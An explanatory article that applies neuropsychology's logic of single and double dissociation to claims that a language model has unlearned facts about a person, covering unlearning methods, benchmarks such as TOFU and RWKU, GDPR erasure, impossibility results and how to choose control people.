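# How to judge a claim that a model no longer knows about a person: the logic of dissociation

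## What unlearning, ablation and dissociation are

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses what it learned from particular data. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pursue it for copyright, safety and privacy reasons. The privacy case often concerns a single person. A model trained on text about someone may later reproduce that text, and some data protection laws give the person a "right to be forgotten". *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 papers published since 2021.

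A developer who reports that a language model no longer knows about a person has often observed only that it stopped answering questions about them correctly. In a database, an administrator can delete the person's record and check that it is gone, but a language model stores what it learned in billions of numbers that training adjusted together, with no separate record for each person. Psychologists who study brain injury have long faced a similar problem. When a patient loses one ability and keeps another, they have to work out what the loss implies about a system that nobody can read directly. Their rules for this inference, especially those based on a pattern called double dissociation, also apply to altered models, with some adjustment.

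### How a model answers a question about a person

Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays", an example from Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*. The model has one task, which is to predict what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the version of GPT-2 that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, took apart. Every layer adds something to every token's vector:

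vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and "basketball" should be among the most probable.

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as a pair of vectors. The first detects a pattern in the residual stream. The neuron adds the second back to the stream, scaled by its activation, a number that depends on how well the pattern matched.

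In Beckmann's simplified account, attention first copies the information "Michael" to the position of the token "Jordan". A neuron there responds to the two names together and writes "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" into the stream. Attention in a later layer then carries this information to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The prompt doesn't mention basketball. The link between Jordan and the sport is in the weights, the numbers fixed by training. The weights stay the same whatever the prompt, while the model computes activations afresh for each prompt and then discards them.

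The example gives Jordan his own neuron for simplicity. Models represent far more features than they have neurons, so a feature usually spreads over many neurons and a neuron takes part in many features. This is called superposition. Beckmann points out that recall works just as well this way, with the weights linking directions in the vector space instead of single neurons. But superposition makes it harder to remove Jordan and leave everyone else in, because a weight that helps produce his sport may also help produce another player's.

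Geva and colleagues tested how information travels through a model when it recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 factual queries each, all of which the model answered correctly. Blocking the last position from drawing on the tokens of the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from drawing on the rest of the question lowered that probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect at earlier layers. From these and further experiments, they reconstructed recall in three steps. Early MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the last token of the name. The relation (what the question asks about the subject) passes to the last position. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the matching attribute. They saw this kind of extraction in roughly 70% of predictions, so it is the usual route but not the only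 one. They also found that the attention layers often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. A model can therefore fail a question about a person because the name no longer brings up the attributes or because nothing extracts them, and the wrong answer may look the same in both cases.

### Unlearning and ablation

Most unlearning requests concern particular passages of text. Entity-level unlearning aims to remove everything a model knows about one entity, here a person. Nobody has a list of everything a model knows about someone, so developers work from a sample. They run the unlearning method on the forget set, which consists of examples about the person. The retain set contains examples whose answers should not change. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites evidence that many methods, when given an entity to remove, still act on the listed instances, and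 that results depend heavily on the forget set's quality.

*Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) made the gap between sample and whole measurable. It used TOFU, a benchmark of invented people, where the researchers know exactly which 20 question-and-answer pairs taught the model about each person. The study compared unlearning on those 20 pairs, the target set, with unlearning on 20 other pairs that the researchers constructed about the same person. The second case is closer to the position of a developer with a real request.

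Ideally, the unlearned model would match a reference model, one trained from scratch without the data about the person. Qiu and colleagues note that this comparison is generally infeasible for large language models, because of the scale of the training data and because outside auditors cannot obtain it. The working goal is therefore for the model to lose the content of the forget set and keep the rest.

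Four families of method come up repeatedly:

- Gradient ascent runs training in the opposite direction, adjusting the weights to raise the model's prediction error on the forget set where ordinary training would lower it.
- Gradient difference raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set at the same time.
- Negative preference optimization, or NPO, treats the forget-set answers as responses to avoid, and pushes less hard as their probability drops below what the original model gave them.
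- Locate-then-edit searches for the weights that carry a fact and rewrites those.

The first three are close relatives. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a single objective with a dial, c, that sets the balance between the two errors. In simplified form, the method minimizes

c × (error on the retain set) − (1 − c) × (error on the forget set)

With c at 0 this is gradient ascent, at 0.5 it is plain gradient difference, and at 1 it is ordinary training on the retain set. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) explains that NPO follows the gradient of gradient ascent with adaptive weights. The refinements address a practical problem with gradient ascent. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) shows that in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, the gradient never shrinks below a fixed positive size,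 so the procedure does not settle and can keep damaging the model after the forget set has been unlearned.

Locate-then-edit comes from model editing, where the developer replaces an old fact with a new one. Unlearning can remove a fact without replacing it.

Ablation means disabling or altering an internal part of a model, such as a neuron, to see what fails. Geva and colleagues set the output of whole MLPs to zero for ten layers in a row. Yona and colleagues multiplied one neuron's activation by a negative number, which reverses the neuron's output. Both interventions change activations while the model runs and leave the weights intact. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), Roll, Kries and colleagues instead set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in a chosen component to zero. They then scored the resulting text for the symptoms that clinicians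 look for in patients who have lost language after brain damage. They call the procedure lesioning. The term comes from neurology, as does most of the thinking about what such damage can show.

### What a lesion shows

The idea behind dissociation goes back at least to 1825, when the French physician Bouillaud wrote that two activities are functionally separate if each can fail without the other. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) quote the passage in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*. A century after Bouillaud, the American psychologist Karl Lashley removed pieces of cortex from trained rats, and his results cast doubt on inferring where an ability is located from the effects of an injury.

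Lashley (1930) reported in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* that rats trained to tell bright from dim lost the habit after injury to the area striata, the visual region at the back of the cortex, but not after injury to any other part. The same injury also abolished their memory of a maze, but so did an injury of equal size anywhere else in the cortex. Blindness did not explain the loss of the maze habit, because rats blinded after training still ran the maze, and destroying the visual area abolished the habit even in rats that had been blind throughout training. The area striata therefore had a specific role in the brightness habit, while for the maze habit only the amount of cortex destroyed mattered.

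His second finding was that less damage was needed to disturb a harder habit. A complex maze habit was disturbed once the injury exceeded 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, while a simpler maze habit survived the loss of as much as 50%. Removing 30% of a rat's cortex from any region would therefore have made it fail the complex maze but still run the simple one. A researcher who had tested only one region might well have concluded that it held the complex habit.

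Lashley held that no lesion destroys a single memory alone, and that related memories are lost together or not at all. He also observed that an animal can fail to recall a habit and still show a trace of it by relearning it with less practice. According to *A little history goes a long way*, the view that memory is spread widely through the brain prevailed for much of the first half of the twentieth century, partly because of his work.

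The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber took up this difficulty in 1955. His example was damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, which makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If the same patients can still tell things apart by touch, the result is a single dissociation, in which one intervention harms performance on X and spares Y. Teuber argued, as Davies (2010) explains in *Double Dissociation*, that this result might show only that visual discrimination is more vulnerable to temporal damage than tactile discrimination. Both could depend on the same tissue, as performance on both of Lashley's mazes did, so the result does not establish that the temporal lobes serve vision and not touch.

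Teuber proposed that a double dissociation would be better evidence. Patient A performs normally on Task I and poorly on Task II, while patient B, whose lesion is in a different place, shows the reverse. More generally, one intervention harms X and spares Y, and another harms Y and spares X. Suppose Task I tests touch and Task II tests vision. The second patient is needed because touch might have survived in A merely because it is robust. If so, damage that spares vision in B should also spare touch, but it doesn't. Teuber called this pattern "conclusive proof" of specificity, which was too strong. Davies, like earlier critics, treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation could overturn.

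Later researchers dropped the requirement that the lesions be in different places, because they wanted to know what the parts of the mind are rather than where they are in the brain. The standard example in this tradition is a pair of patients known by their initials.

HM was Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy. A surgeon removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain to stop the seizures. The operation eased them, but it left him unable to form lasting memories of new events and facts, as *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* relates. He could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds. His digit span, the longest string of digits a person can repeat back, was normal at six forwards and five backwards.

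On its own, HM's case fitted the theory most psychologists held in the 1960s, that new material reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. Long-term memory would then need everything short-term memory needs plus something more, which HM had lost. The theory also predicted that nobody could lose short-term memory and still be able to learn.

The patient KF had a severely impaired short-term memory but could learn new material normally. Warrington and Shallice (1969) described him in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, when he was 28 and had fractured his skull in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. His digit span was two, and on some attempts one or none. Yet he scored 14.5 on a standard test of learning word pairs, compared with an average of 15.72 (standard deviation 2.81) for healthy people of his age. He learned a list of ten words in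 seven trials, while healthy subjects took nine on average, and he could still recall seven of the words two months later. Davies reports that Shallice's first response on hearing of the case was that it was theoretically impossible. Together, HM and KF made the single-path theory hard to defend and supported a model in which new material can reach long-term memory without passing through the store that digit span measures.

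Both cases are less tidy than the textbook version. When digits came in pairs, KF repeated 39 of 40 correctly if they were printed but only 28 of 40 if they were spoken. His loss was therefore in memory for heard words and numbers, and a tester who used only printed material would have underestimated it. For HM's case, *A cognitive nose?*, a review of research on memory for smells, cites recent work in which patients with medial temporal damage show some impairment over short delays, though it is milder than their long-term memory impairment. A "spared" ability has turned out to be one that is much less affected, as is often true in models too.

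### What the inference assumes

Inferring a system's structure from the effects of damage relies on three assumptions, which Davies sets out for human patients. Each has a counterpart when the damaged system is a model.

Modularity is the assumption that the mind consists of somewhat independent components, so that one can fail while another works. Applied to a model, it means that some set of weights, or some direction in the vector space, supports the model's knowledge of the target person and can be damaged without much harm to its knowledge of other people. Superposition is a reason to doubt this assumption, which may hold for some people but not others.

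Subtractivity is the assumption that damage removes or impairs components but does not add new ones. A patient may work around a deficit, but only by using components that were there before. For a model, the assumption is that the intervention only removed something. Some unlearning methods also add new behavior. *Replay What Matters* (2026) describes preference optimization, which trains the model to answer forget-set prompts with refusals. These refusals are added on top of whatever was there. Roll and colleagues caution that even zeroing out weights can put a model into states unlike any it passed through in training.

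Universality is the assumption that all healthy people share the same basic architecture. Without it, HM and KF would be two differently built minds, and we could learn nothing about either by comparing them. For models, the assumption is that the two altered models were organized alike before anyone altered them. This is safer to assume of models than of patients, since two copies of the same weights are identical. Generalizing from one model to another is less secure. Roll and colleagues lesioned five small models from three families and found very similar symptom profiles across broad kinds of language failure, with similarity scores between 0.91 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But when Yona and colleagues looked for single neurons tied to single entities, they found clear causal effects in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and weaker ones in the other six.

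### The form of a removal claim

To claim that a model no longer knows about a person is to claim that it can't answer questions about that person but can still answer questions about other people. The second condition is necessary because a model that produces only gibberish would meet the first. Evaluations of entity-level unlearning test both. *Opt-Out* (2024), for example, uses a dataset with 20 real entities to remove, chosen from the most popular pages on Wikipedia, and 144 neighboring entities to keep. It has 15,651 examples to forget and 90,954 to retain.

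Ablation results take the same form. In one experiment, Yona and colleagues picked out a neuron in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that responded consistently to Barack Obama's name, and multiplied its activation by −3. On a scale where the intact model scores 1.0, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall of facts about Donald Trump, the control person, stayed at 0.996.

This is a striking single dissociation, but it is open to Teuber's objection. The facts about Obama may have been more fragile in this model than the facts about Trump, so that any disturbance of that size in the early layers would have disrupted them first, just as any large lesion impaired rats' performance in the complex maze. Psychologists call such a result a resource artifact. The gap between 0.123 and 0.996 does not rule this out, since Lashley's rats could fail one maze completely and run the other without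 error. The missing evidence is a second copy of the same model, altered with Trump as the target and Obama as the control person, in which the facts about Trump are disrupted and the facts about Obama remain intact.

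## Stating what is claimed to be gone

Suppose someone ran the missing experiment with Trump as the target, and the model failed to recall facts about Trump but still recalled those about Obama. That would answer Teuber's objection, but it wouldn't show what had happened to the facts about Obama in the first copy. Those facts were still in the model, because Yona and colleagues had changed no weights, and switching off the intervention would bring every one of them back. Someone could truthfully report that this model "no longer knew" about Obama, but a reader could easily take that to mean the facts had been erased.

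### Five claims

The sentence "the model no longer knows about this person" can stand for any of five claims, and a different observation would refute each.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The model does not state the facts in reply to ordinary questions | Correct answers to ordinary questions, more often than guessing would produce |
| Access loss | The weights still hold the facts, but certain routes to them fail | A correct answer by a route that the claim lists as closed, such as a reversed question |
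| Erasure | The weights no longer carry the information | The facts return after further training that did not supply them |
| Selectivity | Nobody else's facts were lost | Facts about other people that the original model gave and the altered one doesn't |
| Localization | The facts had their own place in the model | Disabling that place spares the facts or takes other people's too, or equal damage elsewhere has the same effect |

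Claims of suppression, access loss and erasure concern the target person, and they get harder to establish in that order. Access loss and erasure can both explain why a model fails to answer questions about the person, so a tester who has seen only those failures can't tell which one is responsible.

In a clear case of suppression, *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* trained a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about an invented author. The overlap between its replies and the true answers fell from 0.98 to 0.01, where 1 is a complete match. But the model still gave the true answers an average length-adjusted probability of 0.35, down from 0.99, and it picked the true answer over false variants 52% of the time, down from 66%. For some methods, suppression like this counts as success. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*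 (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove all knowledge of an entity, but defines success as answering "Unknown" or something similar to every question about it, which a model could do while retaining all the facts.

Unlearning is often not selective in practice. *From Anchors to Supervision* built forget sets for famous people from little more than their names and then applied negative preference optimization (NPO). The model's score fell from 0.68 to 0.33 on questions about the targets, and from 0.69 to 0.40 on questions about closely related subjects.

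Localization is a claim about the model before anyone altered it. Successfully removing one person's facts doesn't establish it, because a method might remove them cleanly by making small changes to weights all over the model. Failure at a task after damage to one place doesn't establish it either, as Lashley's maze results showed.

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request the erasure of personal data that someone has processed unlawfully. Velli notes that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, recalled this right in its opinion on AI models. The opinion (EDPB, 2024) answers the Irish authority's question about when a model counts as anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR. According to Enzai's *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models*, a model is anonymous if it is unlikely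 that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it or extract those data through queries. Authorities decide case by case, and the opinion does not bind companies. On the scale above, the query condition requires a stronger claim than suppression, because a refusal that a rephrased question gets around would not meet it. Access loss might meet it, if every route a user could plausibly try has failed. The identification condition may also cover what someone could get out of the weights themselves. In 2026 the EDPB opened two further texts to consultation, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) and *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The second, adopted on 7 July, confirms that the GDPR covers scraping for training data when it collects personal data.

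### The listed facts and the rest

All five claims refer to "the facts" about a person, of which the forget set is usually only a sample. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* puts the difficulty into symbols. A model with weights θ has to forget an entity O. The target set S_T contains everything the model knows about O, while the unlearning method H works on a forget set S_F:

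new θ = H(θ, S_F)

The evaluation E has to use the target set all the same:

score = E(new θ, S_T)

If the two sets are identical, a method that removes only the listed sentences gets a perfect score. If S_F is a sample, the score depends on whether the forgetting extends to the person's unlisted facts without affecting facts about anyone else.

A developer handling a real request usually has to build the forget set, S_F, by questioning the model. The study imitated this by having the model write questions about an author, answer them and check its answers repeatedly. It then applied NPO with ordinary training on a retain set. Using the 20 true question-and-answer pairs lowered the average probability of the true answers from 0.99 to 0.03, while using 20 constructed pairs lowered it only to 0.51. Collecting more pairs gave diminishing returns. On a measure of overlap with the target set,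 10 constructed pairs scored 0.21 and 40 scored 0.41, and collecting the 40 took almost 36 rounds of questioning. Most methods also did more damage to the rest of the model as the forget set grew.

These measurements are possible only because TOFU's people are invented. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write question-and-answer pairs for 200 authors, trained a model on all of them and then tested whether unlearning methods could remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. Three further sets of questions test for damage to knowledge increasingly distant from the target: other invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. However, the model learned about each invented author late in training and from a single source. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning* found that facts learned this way are more easily damaged than facts from a model's original training, so a method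 that succeeds on TOFU may do worse on a real person.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses real people instead, 200 of the most famous on Wikipedia. It supplies no forget set or retain set, because a model may have learned a single fact from many documents and finding them all is infeasible. It tests removal with 13,131 questions and prompts, more than half of them designed to trick the model into revealing what it appears to have lost. Another 11,379 test knowledge of related subjects. The researchers kept only questions that LLaMA3 8B could answer beforehand, so they know that the facts they test were present in that model, but they still don't have the target set.

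For ELUDe, the dataset in *Opt-Out*, GPT-4o turned each paragraph of a person's Wikipedia page into as many questions as it could, about 647 per person on average. These questions cover far more of what a model knows about a person than 20 pairs do, although a model may know things about a celebrity that Wikipedia leaves out.

TOFU and RWKU also differ over who is likely to ask to be forgotten. In TOFU, Maini and colleagues doubt that it is meaningful to make a model forget a former president, and they expect requests from people who appear in only a few documents. For RWKU, Jin and colleagues chose the most famous people because every model knows them. A regional politician or a well-known surgeon falls between these two groups, and neither benchmark gives much guidance on such cases.

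Work from 2026 suggests that common unlearning methods still remove little beyond the listed facts. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a model ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors and requested the removal of only five. After 60 steps of gradient ascent, the average probability of the requested answers had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312, and that of the omitted facts about the same authors from 0.996 to 0.624. The probability for facts about other authors, which nobody had asked to remove, had fallen almost as far, from 0.995 to 0.658, so nearly all of the apparent spread to the omitted facts was general damage. Without the figure for other authors, a developer could easily have reported that spread as progress toward entity-level unlearning.

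When Kim and colleagues padded the list with five facts per author that the model had never learned, the probability of the answers about other authors dropped to 0.412, while the probability of the requested facts fell only slightly further, to 0.292. Someone who lists everything about themselves to be safe may therefore mostly harm the model's knowledge of other people. Kim and colleagues propose building the list from facts that the model reproduces consistently when questioned repeatedly.

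Han and colleagues observe that editing methods usually compute a separate weight change for each fact, and that these changes can conflict, so some phrasings of a question still bring out the answer. Their own method pushes the changes for one person toward a common direction.

### One biography and its boundary

Even a complete list would leave open which facts belong on it. Edda Marrow, an invented person, was born in Bergen in 1961, trained as a hydrologist and founded the instrument maker Northlight. Her husband is the novelist Tomas Hale, her mother is the painter Ruth Marrow, and she has a brother, Per. A model has learned all of this, and Marrow asks the developer to remove her from it.

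Her birthplace and training are easy cases because they are facts about her alone. Her marriage is also a fact about Hale. If the model can no longer tell a reader of Hale's novels who his wife is, it has lost a fact about a man who made no request, but if it can, it still retains a fact about Marrow. The founding of Northlight raises the same problem because it is also a fact about the company.

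Per is a harder case. The developer might remove the fact that Edda and Per are siblings, but as long as the model knows that Ruth is the mother of both, it can work the relationship out. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, call it superficial unlearning when a method removes only the fact itself, and deep unlearning when it also breaks the chains of facts that would let the model reconstruct it. They treat a chain as being as strong as its weakest link:

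confidence in a chain = the lowest confidence in any fact in it

Deep unlearning succeeds when the model's confidence in the target fact, and in every supporting chain, is below a chosen threshold, so it is enough to break one link in each chain. The candidates here are the facts that Ruth is Edda's mother and that Ruth is Per's mother. Given Marrow's request, the first is plainly the better one to remove. However, the method of Wang and colleagues removes the set of links in which the model has the lowest combined confidence. If the model happened to be less sure about Per's mother, the method would remove that fact in response to his sister's request.

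Jin and colleagues argue that choosing whole people as targets makes the boundary of the removal clear. The boundary is clear for the name but much less clear for the facts. *GONE* (2026) reports that on RWKU a method with a sharply drawn boundary still loses accuracy on neighbors whose facts are entangled with the target's. ELUDe illustrates how this can happen. Its neighbors are people whose Wikipedia pages and the target's page link to each other, so questions drawn from a neighbor's page may state facts about the target. Hale's page would mention his wife, and a retain set built from it could train the model to retain facts about her.

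A removal claim therefore needs a rule written down before testing. One workable rule is that the model should give no facts in reply to a question that names Marrow, never produce her name, and keep everything else. Under this rule, the model may say that Hale is married but not to whom, and it should keep its knowledge of Per's mother. A tester shouldn't count the loss of Hale's wife's name against selectivity, because the rule requires it. The rule leaves some information in place, such as the birthplace of Northlight's founder. A stricter rule would remove that too, but would also remove more of what the model knows about other people.

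### The reference model

The natural standard of comparison is a reference model trained without the data about the person. This is better than a score of zero because a model can be right about someone it has never encountered. In an early trial for TOFU, Maini and colleagues let GPT-4 invent 50 authors freely. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, with a heavy concentration in 1975. A model trained on 49 of these authors would have a good chance of guessing the birth year of the fiftieth. The final version of TOFU sets such attributes in advance to make the authors more varied.

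TOFU can supply a reference model with little compute, by fine-tuning on every author except those in the forget set. Its measure of forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with this reference, so a higher value means less evidence of a difference. In the NPO comparison above, *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning* obtained 0.53 with the true pairs and 0.09 with the constructed ones, compared with 0.03 for the model before unlearning.

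The reference model depends on where the boundary lies. If a developer leaves out every document that names Marrow, the reference model will also contain less information about Hale and Northlight. If the developer leaves out only Marrow's own page, the reference model will probably still contain information about the marriage.

For real people there is usually no reference model, and *Opt-Out* omits the comparison for ELUDe as impossible. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still defines the goal as approximating a retrained model, but uses related and general text as a substitute retain set. Recovery tests also need a reference model, to distinguish facts that return from facts the model learns afresh.

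### Why matching the reference can be impossible

Many developers would like to unlearn using only the trained model and the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that such methods cannot, in general, match the retrained reference model. They define retrain equivalence as a small average squared difference between the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models. They call a method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set, as plain gradient ascent and NPO do.

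The proof concerns linear regression with more adjustable weights than the data can pin down. Two models learn from the same two datasets in opposite orders, and end up with slightly different weights. Both then undergo the same gradient ascent on the same forget set. After t steps,

difference in weights = (I + M)^t × difference before unlearning

where I leaves the difference as it is and M depends on the step size and the forget examples. In directions that the forget examples touch, every step stretches the difference. In all other directions it stays the same. The two models' predictions therefore move apart exponentially, and after enough steps at most one of them can be close to a given retrained model.

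Giving each model its own reference, retrained in its own order, doesn't fix the method in the long run, because the two references stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep diverging.

Yu and colleagues also ran experiments beyond linear regression, on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model in the same four stages, but varied whether the stage that taught it to refuse unsafe requests came first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusals. Models trained in different orders diverged within a few steps, and their loss of accuracy in mathematics varied by over 20%. Unlearning was almost always slowest when the refusal stage had come last. In another test, on a 3-billion-weight model, they unlearned one wording of a response and measured whether another wording with the same meaning also became less likely. It became much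 less likely under two training orders and survived under four. Both experiments removed ways of responding, so they do not show how large the effect would be for facts about a person.

The theorem does not rule out methods that use the retain data or the training history, or preparing for deletion during training. Some certified methods guarantee closeness to the reference under stronger assumptions about access to the data or the model. A local method may also bring a particular model close to its reference, but it cannot guarantee this for every model, and nobody can check the result without the reference.

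Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, found a second obstacle, which does not depend on training in stages. A learner that stores only the smallest number it has seen will store 3 whether it was trained on 3, 5 and 9 or on 3, 8 and 9. If it is then asked to forget the 3, the right answer is 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. A method that receives only the stored 3 and the deletion request can't tell the two cases apart, so it can't get both right. To do so, the model must store more information. For a simple learner of this kind, Radić and colleagues prove that the amount it must store grows at least in proportion to the number of examples it may later have to forget. A model built to forget people on request, with no other records to consult, may therefore have to remember more about its training data than an ordinary one.

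## Choosing the people and questions for comparison

When there is no reference model, a tester has to judge whether a removal was selective by asking the altered model about other people. If the model still knows them, the tester concludes that only the target has gone. The strength of that conclusion depends on which people the tester chose. A model that has forgotten Edda Marrow but can still describe Napoleon may have lost Marrow alone, or every Norwegian scientist, or everyone who appeared only a few dozen times in its training data. Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about patients who seem to have lost only their knowledge of people, and much of the argument is about what the researchers compared people with.

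### Patients who lost their knowledge of people

*Loss of memory for people following temporal lobe damage* (Ellis, Young and Critchley, 2002) describes KS, a 40-year-old woman with a history of epilepsy whose surgeons had removed the front part of her right temporal lobe. She had a severe loss of memory for people, but her memory was otherwise very good. Her IQ was 119, and she scored 122 on a standard battery of memory tests. She remembered her own life well, apart from the people in it. She also had no general loss of knowledge about living things, such as plants and animals, that could explain her loss of memory for people.

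On these comparisons, KS had lost only her knowledge of people. But Ellis and colleagues found that she also had trouble with famous animals, famous buildings and product names. Like people, each of these is a particular thing with its own name, and knowing about buildings in general doesn't supply the facts about a particular one. Her "person" deficit may therefore have been a deficit for unique items, and people are the unique items we notice most. A researcher who had compared people only with ordinary living things would have missed this.

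KS was also a single case, so Teuber's objection applied to her, and facts about people might just be easier to lose. In 2004, Thompson and colleagues reported two patients who seemed to answer this objection. Both had semantic dementia, a disease that shrinks the front of the temporal lobes and gradually destroys knowledge of words, objects and people. According to Gainotti's *Differential aspects of familiar people recognition disorders* (2026), JP, whose damage was mainly on the right, had a severe loss of knowledge about people but knew relatively well what objects and animals were. MA, whose damage was mainly on the left, still knew people well but had poor general knowledge. This double dissociation suggested that the right temporal lobe has a special role in knowledge of people and the left in knowledge of everything else.

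Snowden, Thompson and Neary (2011), in *Famous People Knowledge and the Right and Left Temporal Lobes*, tested that idea in patients with semantic dementia, using famous faces, famous names and general knowledge. They compared how performance ranked across the tasks and found no sign that right-sided damage was especially bad for knowledge of people or left-sided damage for general knowledge. Performance depended instead on the form of the question. Patients with mainly right-sided damage did relatively worse with faces and other visual material, and those with mainly left-sided damage did worse with names and other verbal material. Two of the patients showed a double dissociation between visual and verbal material.

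One pattern can easily pass for the other. If a tester uses photographs to ask about people and words to ask about objects, patients with right-sided damage will seem to have lost people and patients with left-sided damage will seem to have lost objects. The tester will find both halves of the double dissociation, although neither group has lost a category. To tell the two explanations apart, the tester has to ask about people by both face and name, and about objects by both picture and word.

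The effect of format probably doesn't explain every case. Gainotti cites three patients with right-sided disease who could not give accurate information about famous people, whether given a face, a voice or a name. He thinks much of the trouble in such patients comes earlier, in the automatic feeling that a face or voice is familiar, but he accepts that these three had lost some of the knowledge itself.

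Rouse, Ramanan and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether a person deficit is only about people, in *The impact of bilateral versus unilateral anterior temporal lobe damage*. They studied 16 people with semantic dementia, which damages both temporal lobes, 17 people whose epilepsy had been treated by removing the front of one temporal lobe (10 on the left, 7 on the right), and 14 healthy volunteers. Participants saw photographs of famous people and did two 44-item tasks, picking the right name from four in one and the right profession in the other. The study also included a control that many earlier studies lacked, a 42-item task of matched difficulty in which participants picked the names of famous landmarks such as the Taj Mahal.

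All three groups of patients did worse than the volunteers on landmarks (P < 0.01 for each). Group membership accounted for 77% of the variation in landmark scores (F(3,16.7) = 63.7, P < 0.0001), compared with 51% for matching faces to names (F(3,43) = 14.7, P < 0.0001). The share of individual patients with a deficit was also at least as high for landmarks:

| Patients | Impaired on names of people | Impaired on names of landmarks | Impaired on professions |
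|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic dementia | 94% | 100% | 88% |
| Left side removed | 70% | 80% | 30% |
| Right side removed | 57% | 86% | 43% |

The two surgical groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks, but a comparison of groups of ten and seven could easily miss a moderate difference.

Rouse and colleagues explain KS's results with a single system for all kinds of knowledge, in which knowledge of specific items is the most vulnerable. Patients with semantic dementia lose the knowledge that distinguishes a dalmatian from other dogs before they lose the knowledge that distinguishes a dog from other mammals. People and landmarks are specific items too, so mild damage affects them first. On this account, the results don't require a separate store for people, or even one for unique items. Gainotti disagrees with this single-system view, but his objection concerns how the brain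 divides up knowledge and does not make objects or animals in general a fair comparison for people.

### Matching the control people

For a model, the equivalent mistake is to compare facts about Marrow with facts about photosynthesis or the French Revolution. A control person should be someone whose facts an untargeted method would remove about as easily as hers. The tester should match people on several properties before anyone tests the altered model, because a tester who has seen the results can usually find a comparison group that makes those results look good.

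Fame is probably the most important of these. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, a sixth of which appeared ten times as often as the others. They then made the models unlearn one attribute, such as the employer, for either the frequent or the infrequent people. In the smallest model, accuracy on direct questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model was given the beginning of a biography to complete, it scored about 20 points higher for the frequent people. For OLMo-7B, whose training data are public, they counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. The model again unlearned the rarer facts faster.

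That count is a better basis for matching than the number of times a name appears. A politician's name may occur a million times in the training data and her birthplace only twenty. When the training data are secret, as they usually are, the tester needs a substitute such as Wikipedia page views. Page views reflect what people have read lately, which may differ from what the model was trained on, so the match is only approximate.

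The model should also have learned about the control person at the same stage of training as the target person, because facts added late, like those about the invented authors in TOFU, are easier to damage. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that two models that handle both images and text showed a collapse in their knowledge of such facts during the first pass of unlearning. An invented author is therefore a poor control for a real surgeon, even if the model answers questions about both equally well.

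The comparison also depends on what the model knew beforehand, since it can't lose a fact it never had. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes an entity only if the original model scores at least 0.5 out of 1 on each of three probes. This is a sensible minimum, but it would let a tester compare a target at 0.95 with a control at 0.55, so the starting scores need matching as well. Screening also involves luck, because a model that guesses a birth year correctly may guess wrongly later with no change to its weights. Running the final test on an untouched copy of the model shows how many facts seem to disappear for this reason alone.

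A score is less reliable when it is based on few facts. If the model can state forty facts about Marrow and four about the control person, losing one fact lowers Marrow's score by 2.5 percentage points and the control's by 25. It is better to choose controls about whom the model can state at least as many facts as about Marrow, and then ask the same number of questions about each person.

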